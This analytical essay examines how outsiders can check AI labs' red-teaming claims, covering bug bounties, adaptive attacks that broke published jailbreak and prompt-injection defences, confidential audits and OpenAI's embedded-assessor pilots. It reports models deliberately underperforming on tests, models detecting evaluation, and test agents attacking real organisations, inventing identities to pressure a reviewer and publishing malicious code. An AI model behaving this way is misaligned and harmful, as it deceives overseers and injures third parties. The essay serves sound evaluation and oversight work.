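It is easy to overlook how the hours were divided among the testers. Anthropic's 3,000 hours average about 16 for each of the 183 people. Ten specialists working full time for two months, with everyone else taking part briefly, would produce a similar total, but their failure to break the system would be much stronger evidence that it is robust.

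Scope also limits what an unclaimed prize can show. GPT-5.5's biology bounty, for instance, could not have revealed the universal jailbreak that the UK's AISI found in the model's cyber safeguards.

A contest could also include a positive control. The lab could have the same people attack a version without the classifiers, or an older version with a known hole. When Anthropic made this kind of comparison with 10,000 machine-written attacks, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers on. The comparison would be even more persuasive with human contestants, because they can change their approach when something fails.

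A lab could publish all of this without revealing the forbidden questions or any winning prompts. OpenAI could start by applying its playbook for outside evaluators to its bounties.

### What happens when the attackers try harder

The best evidence that a lab needs determined outsiders comes from researchers who attacked other people's defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a model by planting instructions in the material it reads. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

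The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, followed each defence's original test procedure and added some tests. For each defence, they chose the type of attack that seemed most likely to work, adapted it and gave it plenty of computing power. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. Because automated judges can be fooled, they checked the successful attacks by hand.

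One defence, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks raised it to 96%. For two other defences, the rate rose from as low as 1% to over 95%. The most resistant of the filters tested still let through 71% of attacks. On a selected set of cases, the human contestants together broke every one, while an automated search broke 69%. That comparison favours the humans, since there were hundreds of them with different ideas and only one program, but it is still a good reason to invite hundreds of people to attack a system.

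Developers had often tested their defences with prompts that worked on older models, or with standard attack programs they hadn't adapted. The low success rates they reported were accurate for those attacks, so they need not have lied. Nasr and colleagues point out that image recognition researchers had learned the same lesson a decade earlier, when simple variations on known attacks kept defeating newly published defences.

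The 90% figure can't be applied to a current commercial model. The researchers mostly tested one defence at a time, while labs combine several, and they gave the attacker some help a customer would not normally have, such as a filter's confidence score. They do report, however, that stacking filters did not stop their attacks. The study does show that a low attack success rate means little until someone has tried to beat that particular defence. The researchers think labs should tell human testers how the defences work, which would make the testers' failures more informative.

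### What outsiders need from a lab

Anyone with a paid account can start attacking a model today, but doing it well is harder because labs watch for the prompts that researchers need to send.

Researchers need a named model version that stays available long enough to finish a study. Fable 5.2 followed 5.1 so soon that a three-month project could end with results about a model most people no longer use. Researchers also need rate limits that allow thousands of requests, since adaptive attacks depend on repeated tries, and an exemption from account bans, since a lab could otherwise end an inconvenient study by enforcing its normal rules.

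Researchers who keep their accounts may still lack legal protection. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced four years ago that it would stop bringing criminal charges over good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. Such protections are less clear for researchers looking for bias or dangerous advice instead of security flaws. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council raised this gap and called for laws that explicitly cover these other risks. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged them.

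HackerOne (2026) has since written a standard safe harbour for companies to adopt. A company that does so promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. The safe harbour covers only systems that the company owns or controls. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer but does not name any lab that has adopted the safe harbour.

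Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. At the same workshop, Nicholas Carlini, who later worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, said that software testers have rules about whom to tell and when. When he found flaws in AI systems, he said, he simply wrote a paper and posted it online.

Two labs have improved their channels for outside reports. OpenAI takes reports through its Safety Bug Bounty and a private programme for biology jailbreaks. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and says it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Neither company mentioned an exemption from account bans when it announced these programmes.

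Anthropic has also published a draft scale for rating the jailbreaks it receives, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Anthropic can raise the calculated rating but not lower it. A fixed rule makes it harder for the lab to dismiss an awkward finding, though Anthropic still assigns the scores.

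A technique scores zero on the last factor, discoverability, if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted researcher keeps it secret. The same jailbreak could therefore get a lower rating if its finder stays quiet. That makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but a low rating isn't evidence that the safeguards held.

### Money, secrecy and who turns up

Critics of bounties have good reason to doubt that the prizes are large enough. Anthropic's $55,000 payout comes to about $15 per hour of contestants' work, and most contestants got nothing. SecurityWeek quotes the company's warning that criminals who could profit from cyberattacks will be motivated to get around its safeguards. Someone who expects to earn millions from a jailbreak is unlikely to hand it over for $50,000. Small prizes are therefore a good reason to distrust a contest that nobody won. They matter much less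 when somebody wins, because it is even worse for the lab if a small prize was enough to get its system broken.

Confidentiality does more damage because, if participants can't speak, the public has to rely on the lab's account of the contest, which removes the main advantage of outside attack. A lab has a legitimate reason to keep a working bioweapons jailbreak secret, but less reason to stop the winner from saying that she won, when, and against which version. A narrower agreement could protect the method and still let her disclose those facts.

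Volunteers are also an unusual sample, because they have spare time and an interest in the subject, and in private programmes they have passed the lab's selection. Public exercises have tried to widen the pool. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 pilot with the US standards agency NIST that was open to any adult living in the United States. It enrolled 457 people, and the organisers invited 30 of the highest scorers to attack office software at a security conference that October. A third exercise, with Singapore's government, looked for bias across nine countries and languages, which begins to fill the gap left by English-only testing.

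These exercises had different goals from the labs' bounties. In the US pilot, participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. Such tests are a sensible way to learn how ordinary products fail, but they reveal little about whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent. The companies in the conference exercise had also applied to take part, so both the companies and the testers were self-selected.

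Outsiders who see only the public product can't switch off its filters to see what the underlying model would do, or test a model that the lab uses only internally. They also find breaks only after users have had access to the product, although invited researchers in programmes like Anthropic's of May 2025 can attack safeguards before release. But most claims that matter to customers are about the public product, and an outsider with an ordinary account can be sure she is testing what customers get.

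### Whether labs respond

Breaking a model shows that a claim was too strong, but it doesn't make the lab correct the claim or repair the model. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Harvard's Belfer Center looked for public responses to outside findings. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They judged that 179 of these concerned a significant risk in an identifiable model or company. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response that the company credited to the finding.

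The 86% figure is better evidence that labs rarely disclose their repairs than that they rarely make them, because the study counts a repair undisclosed by the lab as no response to the warning. For instance, OpenAI's repair of GPT-6.2 Astra would not have counted if only SecureBio had written about it. Companies may also avoid crediting a particular finding because they were already working on the problem.

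Visible government responses were also uncommon. The Belfer researchers found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings they could track, and only one case involved binding action.

When a lab tries to fix a flaw without announcing it, the person who found the flaw can still run her attack again on the new version. If the attack works, the flaw is still there. If it fails, the lab may have fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked her wording, and she would have to try variations to find out which. A one-week contest leaves no time for that, so researchers need access that continues after they report a flaw.

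## The case for confidential examination by independent assessors

Outsiders can't see a red team's failed attacks, even if they read the lab's report carefully or attack the model skillfully themselves. The lab's files contain those attacks, along with records of which version each team tested, arguments over doubtful cases, and runs that nobody wrote up. An independent assessor can read the files under a confidentiality agreement, check the lab's public claims against them, and publish her conclusions without releasing the files.

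Anthropic's ruling on the disputed Trajectory Labs sessions illustrates why someone might want independent assessors to examine evidence confidentially. A reader who doubts the ruling needs the transcripts to check it, but publishing the ones that ended in a working exploit would show other people how to get one. Redacting the sensitive passages wouldn't help much, because those are the passages in dispute.

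Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the details that determine whether a safety claim is true are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. A layperson who read a full conversation about growing a virus probably couldn't tell whether the model had given real help or a muddled textbook summary. They add that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given how that has gone in other industries.

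As a remedy, they propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts would use deep but secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The auditors would examine the company as a whole, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer, and because people easily mistake a result about one component for a result about the entire system. For example, a red team might spend 2,000 hours testing a filter while the lab's own staff use the same model with no filter.

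Some of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would do this kind of work and which OpenAI has since invited in. The paper notes that being listed doesn't imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer. But these co-authors would benefit from more demand for assessors, which is a reason to look closely at how much an assessor could establish.

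An assessor with the attack log could check the lab's grading, which nobody can do from a system card. Suppose the log contains 41,200 requests that the lab's judge marked as failures. To look for successes that the judge missed, she could draw 200 at random and have her own experts grade them. If the judge was wrong about 2% of the requests, her sample has about a 98% chance of including at least one mistake. If the judge was wrong about only one in a thousand, the log would still contain about 41 missed successes, but her chance of finding any would fall to 18%. She would then do better to start with the long answers and the borderline cases.

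### Four levels of assurance

Two assessors can both say they "reviewed" a lab's red teaming even if one read a summary and the other spent months with the logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such reviews. A higher level means the assessor saw more, took less on trust and can therefore be more confident in the result.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Assessors at this level depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. AAL-2 requires assessors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, assessors make even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they can rule out deception by the company about anything that matters.

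The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. It sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the paper calls for research and early pilots to change that.

In rough terms, an AAL-1 assessor checking the invented claim that testers spent 2,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak could report that the log she received supports it, assuming the lab gave her the whole log. At AAL-2 she could also compare the log with other internal records and question the people who ran the test. She would need AAL-4 to rule out that the lab had prepared false records for her. So for now, a confidential examination offers decent protection against carelessness and flattering judgement calls, but weaker protection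 against a determined lie. This weakness may matter less than it seems to, because most doubts about system cards concern generous readings and missing details, and a forged log would require several employees to keep quiet.

Besides transcripts, the paper's list of useful evidence includes model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company allocates its computing power. Assessors could use the computing records to settle some claims that readers can't check. For example, OpenAI reports using over 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and that much computing should appear in its records.

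A few members of the assessor's team could read especially sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse documents that the company won't show to outsiders. That would protect the secrets, but the assessor would have to trust the AI system, and would want to know who built it and what it had left out.

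The paper also warns that an assessment's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each assessment state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. If models are replaced as quickly as Fable 5.1 was, a slow assessment might lapse before it is finished. To address this, the paper proposes examining slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, reviewing again after a major release or serious incident, and monitoring fast-changing areas automatically.

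### Reviewing the method

In the lightest form of confidential examination, assessors review how the lab ran its test without rerunning it. OpenAI used this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Safeguards on such a model offer little protection, because users can train them away. OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss as a malicious person might, to see whether it could reach the level of biological or cyber capability that the company classes as "High".

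OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company didn't ask outsiders to repeat the experiment because few organisations other than the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise. Instead, over several weeks, OpenAI showed the outsiders records of the test runs and the details of its retraining method, and collected their recommendations. Some of these changed the final procedure. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

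This kind of review is good at catching badly designed tests, and can do so early enough for the lab to fix them. A reviewer who learned that all the attackers wrote in English could point out the gap before the lab spent another thousand hours on testing. The published list of rejected advice also lets readers judge whether the lab's reasons for rejecting it were good. But the reviewers worked from records OpenAI had selected and had no way to produce results of their own, so they could vouch for the reasoning far better than for the data.

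For GPT-5, OpenAI combined outside review with outside testing. It gave some organisations early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards. Several of these organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI says this helped them identify cases where a model deliberately underperformed on a test. An ordinary attacker, who sees only the final answer, could easily mistake such underperformance for a lack of ability.

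### Reading the lab's own risk assessment

An assessor can also examine the lab's whole argument that its risks are acceptable, including the parts it has removed from the public version. METR did this for Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. In one review it found that the evidence in a section did not adequately support the conclusion.

That criticism doesn't mean the conclusion was false, since Anthropic might have been right for reasons it hadn't written down. When an argument looks thin, someone who has read the full text knows whether the missing support was redacted. Readers of the redacted report don't, so they can't make the criticism with any confidence.

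METR has also examined several companies in a single exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what those models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR also ran its own evaluations on the models, so it didn't have to rely entirely on the companies' own documents. It wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to product launches, so a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by keeping a powerful model in-house.

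### Why assessors want to move in

Until recently, most outside testers received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before its release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, it matters whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, so they may not behave typically in a final test.

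Apollo Research's main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says tests of the final version could not have caught such a problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It proposes embedding evaluators in the company with the same access as employees.

In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on the 12th OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

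Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors. The company wants them to examine its safety cases, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It consists of specific claims that evidence can test, along with their assumptions and limits. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence holds up and whether its staff followed the safety case's conditions.

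A claim that no attacker found a universal jailbreak would fit this format well. OpenAI's priorities include a suitable test, in which assessors would check whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks. The assessors would have "grey box" access, which generally means partial knowledge of how a system works.

### What the November pilots allow

On 16 November 2026, four organisations agreed to send staff into OpenAI, according to the company's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They were Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes their terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, the outsiders can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems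 and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of its training).

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings reveal during training | The internals of models, through Goodfire's own software |
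| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including any its tests missed | Checkpoints, records of training and testing, monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected evaluations, earlier transcripts, safety case documents |

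OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four projects is mainly about misuse, so even if they all go perfectly, a customer still won't know from them whether to believe a system card that reports no universal jailbreaks. One of the four claims Apollo set out to assess is a different kind of red-teaming claim, that strong evaluations and red teaming do not get the models to subvert control.

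Transluce's project comes closest to what a check of red-teaming claims would require, because it examines the quality of a lab's own tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks of access from early December. They can read raw chains of thought, work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and study many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can also run some of their own tests and tools on the available models and compare the results with those of OpenAI's evaluations.

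Transluce doesn't say who will choose the transcripts. If it can draw them at random, it can use the kind of calculation described earlier to estimate how often OpenAI's evaluations misjudged what a model did. If OpenAI picks them, even several thousand transcripts might reveal little about the rest.

OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff members, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

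Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee is supposed to be independent of the company's management, but it is part of the OpenAI organisation, so no complete outsider would decide the disagreement.

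Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Besides the claim about red teaming, they aim to check whether training encouraged models to subvert control, whether models tried to do so during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. A model that passes every formal test might still misbehave during internal use, so records of that use are a valuable check on the tests.

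METR has more freedom over a smaller area. It can set its own priorities and change its searches as it learns more, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected and the agreed access and resources. Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He is glad that OpenAI is getting the help, and its customers might be too, but helping to build a safer model is a different service from telling the public whether the company's claims are true.

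### Who decides what the public learns

A confidential examination is useful to outsiders only if the assessor can tell them what she concluded. Under the contracts that OpenAI excerpted in November 2025, assessors could use their work in research publications only if OpenAI approved each publication in writing. OpenAI said it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The restrictions were tighter for unreleased models. Anything an assessor produced or discovered by using one was confidential until the model was public. An assessor who tested a model before launch could therefore publish after the launch with OpenAI's approval, but would need special permission to publish anything about a model that OpenAI used only internally. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality duties lapsed after two years, except those covering trade secrets. By then, the model would probably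 be several generations old.

Needing OpenAI's approval hasn't stopped critical organisations from publishing. OpenAI lists METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's report on an earlier model, o1, among the work it reviewed before publication. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't mean that OpenAI changed anything, but readers may reasonably wonder whether METR would have written the same post without that requirement, and they have no way to find out.

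Another clause in the excerpts limited what readers could learn even more, because it made the terms of the agreement confidential. An assessor bound by such a clause might be able to publish a finding but not to explain that she had seen only two of the ten tests she asked for. Readers would then tend to assume that she had seen everything she needed.

The November 2026 pilots changed this. Apollo Research made what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, an essential part of its agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce has editorial control of its report, under similar rules,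 and plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

A right to redact is better than a right of approval, because a company that can veto a report may keep the public from ever learning that it existed. If the company can only redact, the assessor can tell readers whether the missing parts were important. Under the principles Constantin describes, companies also get time to fix problems before publication, which is sensible when a finding would help attackers, provided that the time has a limit.

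The remaining restrictions could keep a serious finding from the public. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if its most worrying finding concerns one of those, only the Safety and Security Committee will read about it, in the unredacted report. Brundage and colleagues also expect full audit reports to go to boards and executives, but in some cases to regulators as well. Sending OpenAI's unredacted report to a regulator would be useful because a regulator could act without OpenAI's agreement.

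Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned a red-teaming run that OpenAI had abandoned after several successful attacks, Apollo would have to find records of the run or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

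One argument for this rule is that employees misremember things, and a company should be able to correct a mistake before the press reports it. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors. But correcting an error normally requires evidence of the error, whereas OpenAI can withhold its confirmation without providing any.

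### The argument over employee-like access

The pilots go further than what OpenAI had offered before, but not as far as Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

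Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's staff may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving deep access to the most important tools and models for assessing timely safety claims.

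How much the missing access matters depends on the claim. To confirm that a contractor sent 6,500 requests, an assessor needs the logs and perhaps the invoices, but not Slack. To learn what the company left out of its report, she has to find things that nobody thought to show her. Those are more likely to turn up in an old message thread or a chat with an engineer than in a folder the company prepared for her. Von Arx made a similar point when she said that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

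Employees also have to feel safe enough to talk. In October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who worked on safety. In their letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied that they had knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs and said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three urged OpenAI to keep Altman's promise and worried that it would give outside auditors much more limited access. The letter gives only their side of a dispute with their former employer. But an engineer who has followed the story might well hesitate to tell an outsider about an abandoned test, especially if OpenAI has to be told about the conversation first.

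After the November announcement, Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this. But he noticed that the company had described the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under another agreement, the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He took this as a sign of retreat and hoped he was wrong.

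Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did, and outsiders have already examined some of its confidential work. METR has reviewed its risk reports, and NPR mentions a recent outside report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models, which led some people to call for regulation. A company's marketing department would not have written that report. But it doesn't show that Anthropic has kept its pledge, because an organisation can write a critical report on one subject without having an employee's general access.

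By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by the attempt to influence its decisions while talks were continuing. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the claims Apollo had set out to check.

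Apollo planned to work in two stages, which may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI's announcement listed the access it would provide for the first stage, and Chen's phrase "initial access" would fit a plan to start with limited access and expand it later. But Meinke was talking about the full scope, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Outsiders can't tell which side is describing the agreement more accurately without seeing it.

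If the narrow reading prevails, Apollo might still be able to comment on whether that part of training encouraged subversion. It would have little basis for judging whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because training records don't show what a model did when employees used it. Apollo's terms allow it to list the questions it couldn't assess, so it could report which of the four claims it had checked and which still rested on OpenAI's word.

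## The case for limiting what is released and who may see it

Some limits that frustrate outside assessors protect people outside the lab. A red team's files can contain attacks that still work, questions that would help someone make a weapon, and passwords belonging to real companies. A lab can release a withheld file later, but it can't take back a file that strangers have copied. Advocates of restriction therefore want labs to start with a small audience and widen it only when they are confident that no harm will follow.

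The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. Its *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests sorts information into three tiers by who may see it. The public gets the research question, the broad methods, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, also get the detailed methods and full threat scenarios. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets stay with the few parties who need them to reduce the risk.

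### How much evidence there is for each danger

The case for secrecy is clearest for working jailbreaks, because anyone who can copy text can use them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that criminals have already become good at bypassing the safeguards of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. That doesn't show that they learned to do this from a lab's published tests.

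AI agents provide a better example of reuse. During a UK government test in July 2026, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. A model from OpenAI picked up an access token that another lab's agent had left in the open. This all happened within four days. The agents reused accounts and a token rather than jailbreaks, but the episode shows how quickly someone else can reuse material left in public.

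Jailbreaks also become less effective over time. Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can hold against old attacks and still fail against adapted ones. An attacker who understands the method behind last year's prompt can therefore rework it, even if copying the prompt no longer works. A lab that redacts a jailbreak's exact wording but explains the technique may therefore be withholding the less dangerous information.

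A test question about why a virus culture failed reveals which step tends to go wrong, even without an answer. The Forum also worries about "attention hazards", meaning that a report could give someone the idea of misusing AI. Both worries are plausible but hard to assess, and the brief gives no example of either having happened. It proposes that labs publish one sample question and leave out details such as the name of the virus. Checkers lose little under this arrangement.

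Detailed descriptions of safeguards might save an attacker weeks of guessing. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), member companies warn that such details could help people exploit the safeguards. Two exercises provide some evidence for this. Nasr's team knew how each defence worked and broke most of them. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that AISI found over a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent after OpenAI gave it helpful-only models and the written reasoning of the system that monitored conversations. Neither exercise included equally skilled attackers without inside knowledge, so we don't know how much that knowledge helped.

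Security engineers have long advised designers to assume that attackers know how a system works, because they usually find out. A filter that fails once someone reads its description was already weak, which is a good reason to show the design to skilled testers early, but not to post it online before they have finished testing.

Private information in logs is a proven problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model broke into a real organisation during four runs of a test, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Publishing those transcripts in full would have exposed a victim that had never agreed to take part. Anthropic promised one lightly redacted transcript, from a different incident, and held back the rest to protect the organisations affected.

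### When outside tests reached real systems

Those break-ins are also relevant to the broader worry that every outside tester is another place where a powerful model can leak or misbehave. Two groups of incidents came to light in the summer of 2026, and on 4 August OpenAI (2026) described its models' part in both.

One incident took place at AISI, which had asked agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI had switched off the models' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

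Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. One involved the stray access token, and in the other the model exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet, although the setup didn't work. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

The other group of incidents involved Irregular, a company that tests models for several labs. Its test networks were supposed to be sealed off, but according to CyberScoop, Irregular said it had "unintentionally" given the models internet access. It had also named a fictional target after a web domain that turned out to be real, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In one of these, Mythos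 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines within about an hour. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation in Irregular's tests.

These incidents are strong evidence that testing without safeguards is dangerous. They are weaker evidence against letting outsiders do such testing, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month during an evaluation OpenAI ran itself. They are no evidence against publishing counts or letting an assessor read a log, because in every case the damage came from a running model with its filters off and a route to the internet.

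The fixes that followed were mostly about containment. AISI is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Irregular has cut off internet access until it has a new process. OpenAI promised to review how it approves lowered safeguards and what it expects from testers on isolation, passwords and stopping a test. Some of these changes will make tests less realistic, since real attackers have internet access, but none of them requires anyone to hide results.

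AISI was also the most open of the three about its test design. It released some of the prompts it had given the agents, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not (Schneier on Security, *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Readers who have the prompts can assess some critics' argument that a model told to hack its way to a goal can hardly be called rogue for hacking.

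### What the labs ask for

The Forum said in August 2025 that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but "do not replace" it. It argues that internal teams know their systems best and that few outside organisations can test them rigorously and securely. Outsiders can confirm the lab's work, test the same claim by other methods, or supply missing expertise. They should get only the information they need, and should first prove that they can protect it.

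Hardly anyone disputes the first part. An assessor with six weeks of access can't do the work of a safety department, and most auditing proposals assume the lab has one. The problem is who decides what the "minimum" is. The Forum itself says a thorough review requires risk analyses, test evidence and the criteria behind the lab's decisions, so even on the labs' terms the minimum need not be small.

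OpenAI's September 2026 principles are friendlier to assessors in tone. Constantin quotes the company as wanting access to let assessors "challenge our assumptions" and reach their own conclusions. *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей*, a Russian news report by Darth Sahara (2026), lists all seven principles. Under these principles, the parties agree on the scope in advance and record the safety claims at issue. Access is proportionate, with intellectual property taken into account, and methods are transparent. Assessors are independent and have demonstrated expertise. They protect confidential material, give practical advice on fixing problems, and publish responsibly.

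Responsible publication gives the lab time to fix a fault before the public hears of it, and a chance to request redactions. Allowing time for repairs makes little sense for a finding such as "the judge marked 300 successes as failures", because an attacker can't use it and the lab can't fix it by changing the model. Recording the lab's claims in advance helps a checker, because the lab can't later pretend it claimed something weaker.

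### Borrowing a custom from software security

The delay before publication comes from coordinated disclosure, the usual way of handling flaws in software. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows an agreed period for repairs, and then publishes the details. Secrecy protects users while the flaw is unrepaired, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report. Once the details are public, other people can test the repair and look for the same mistake in other software.

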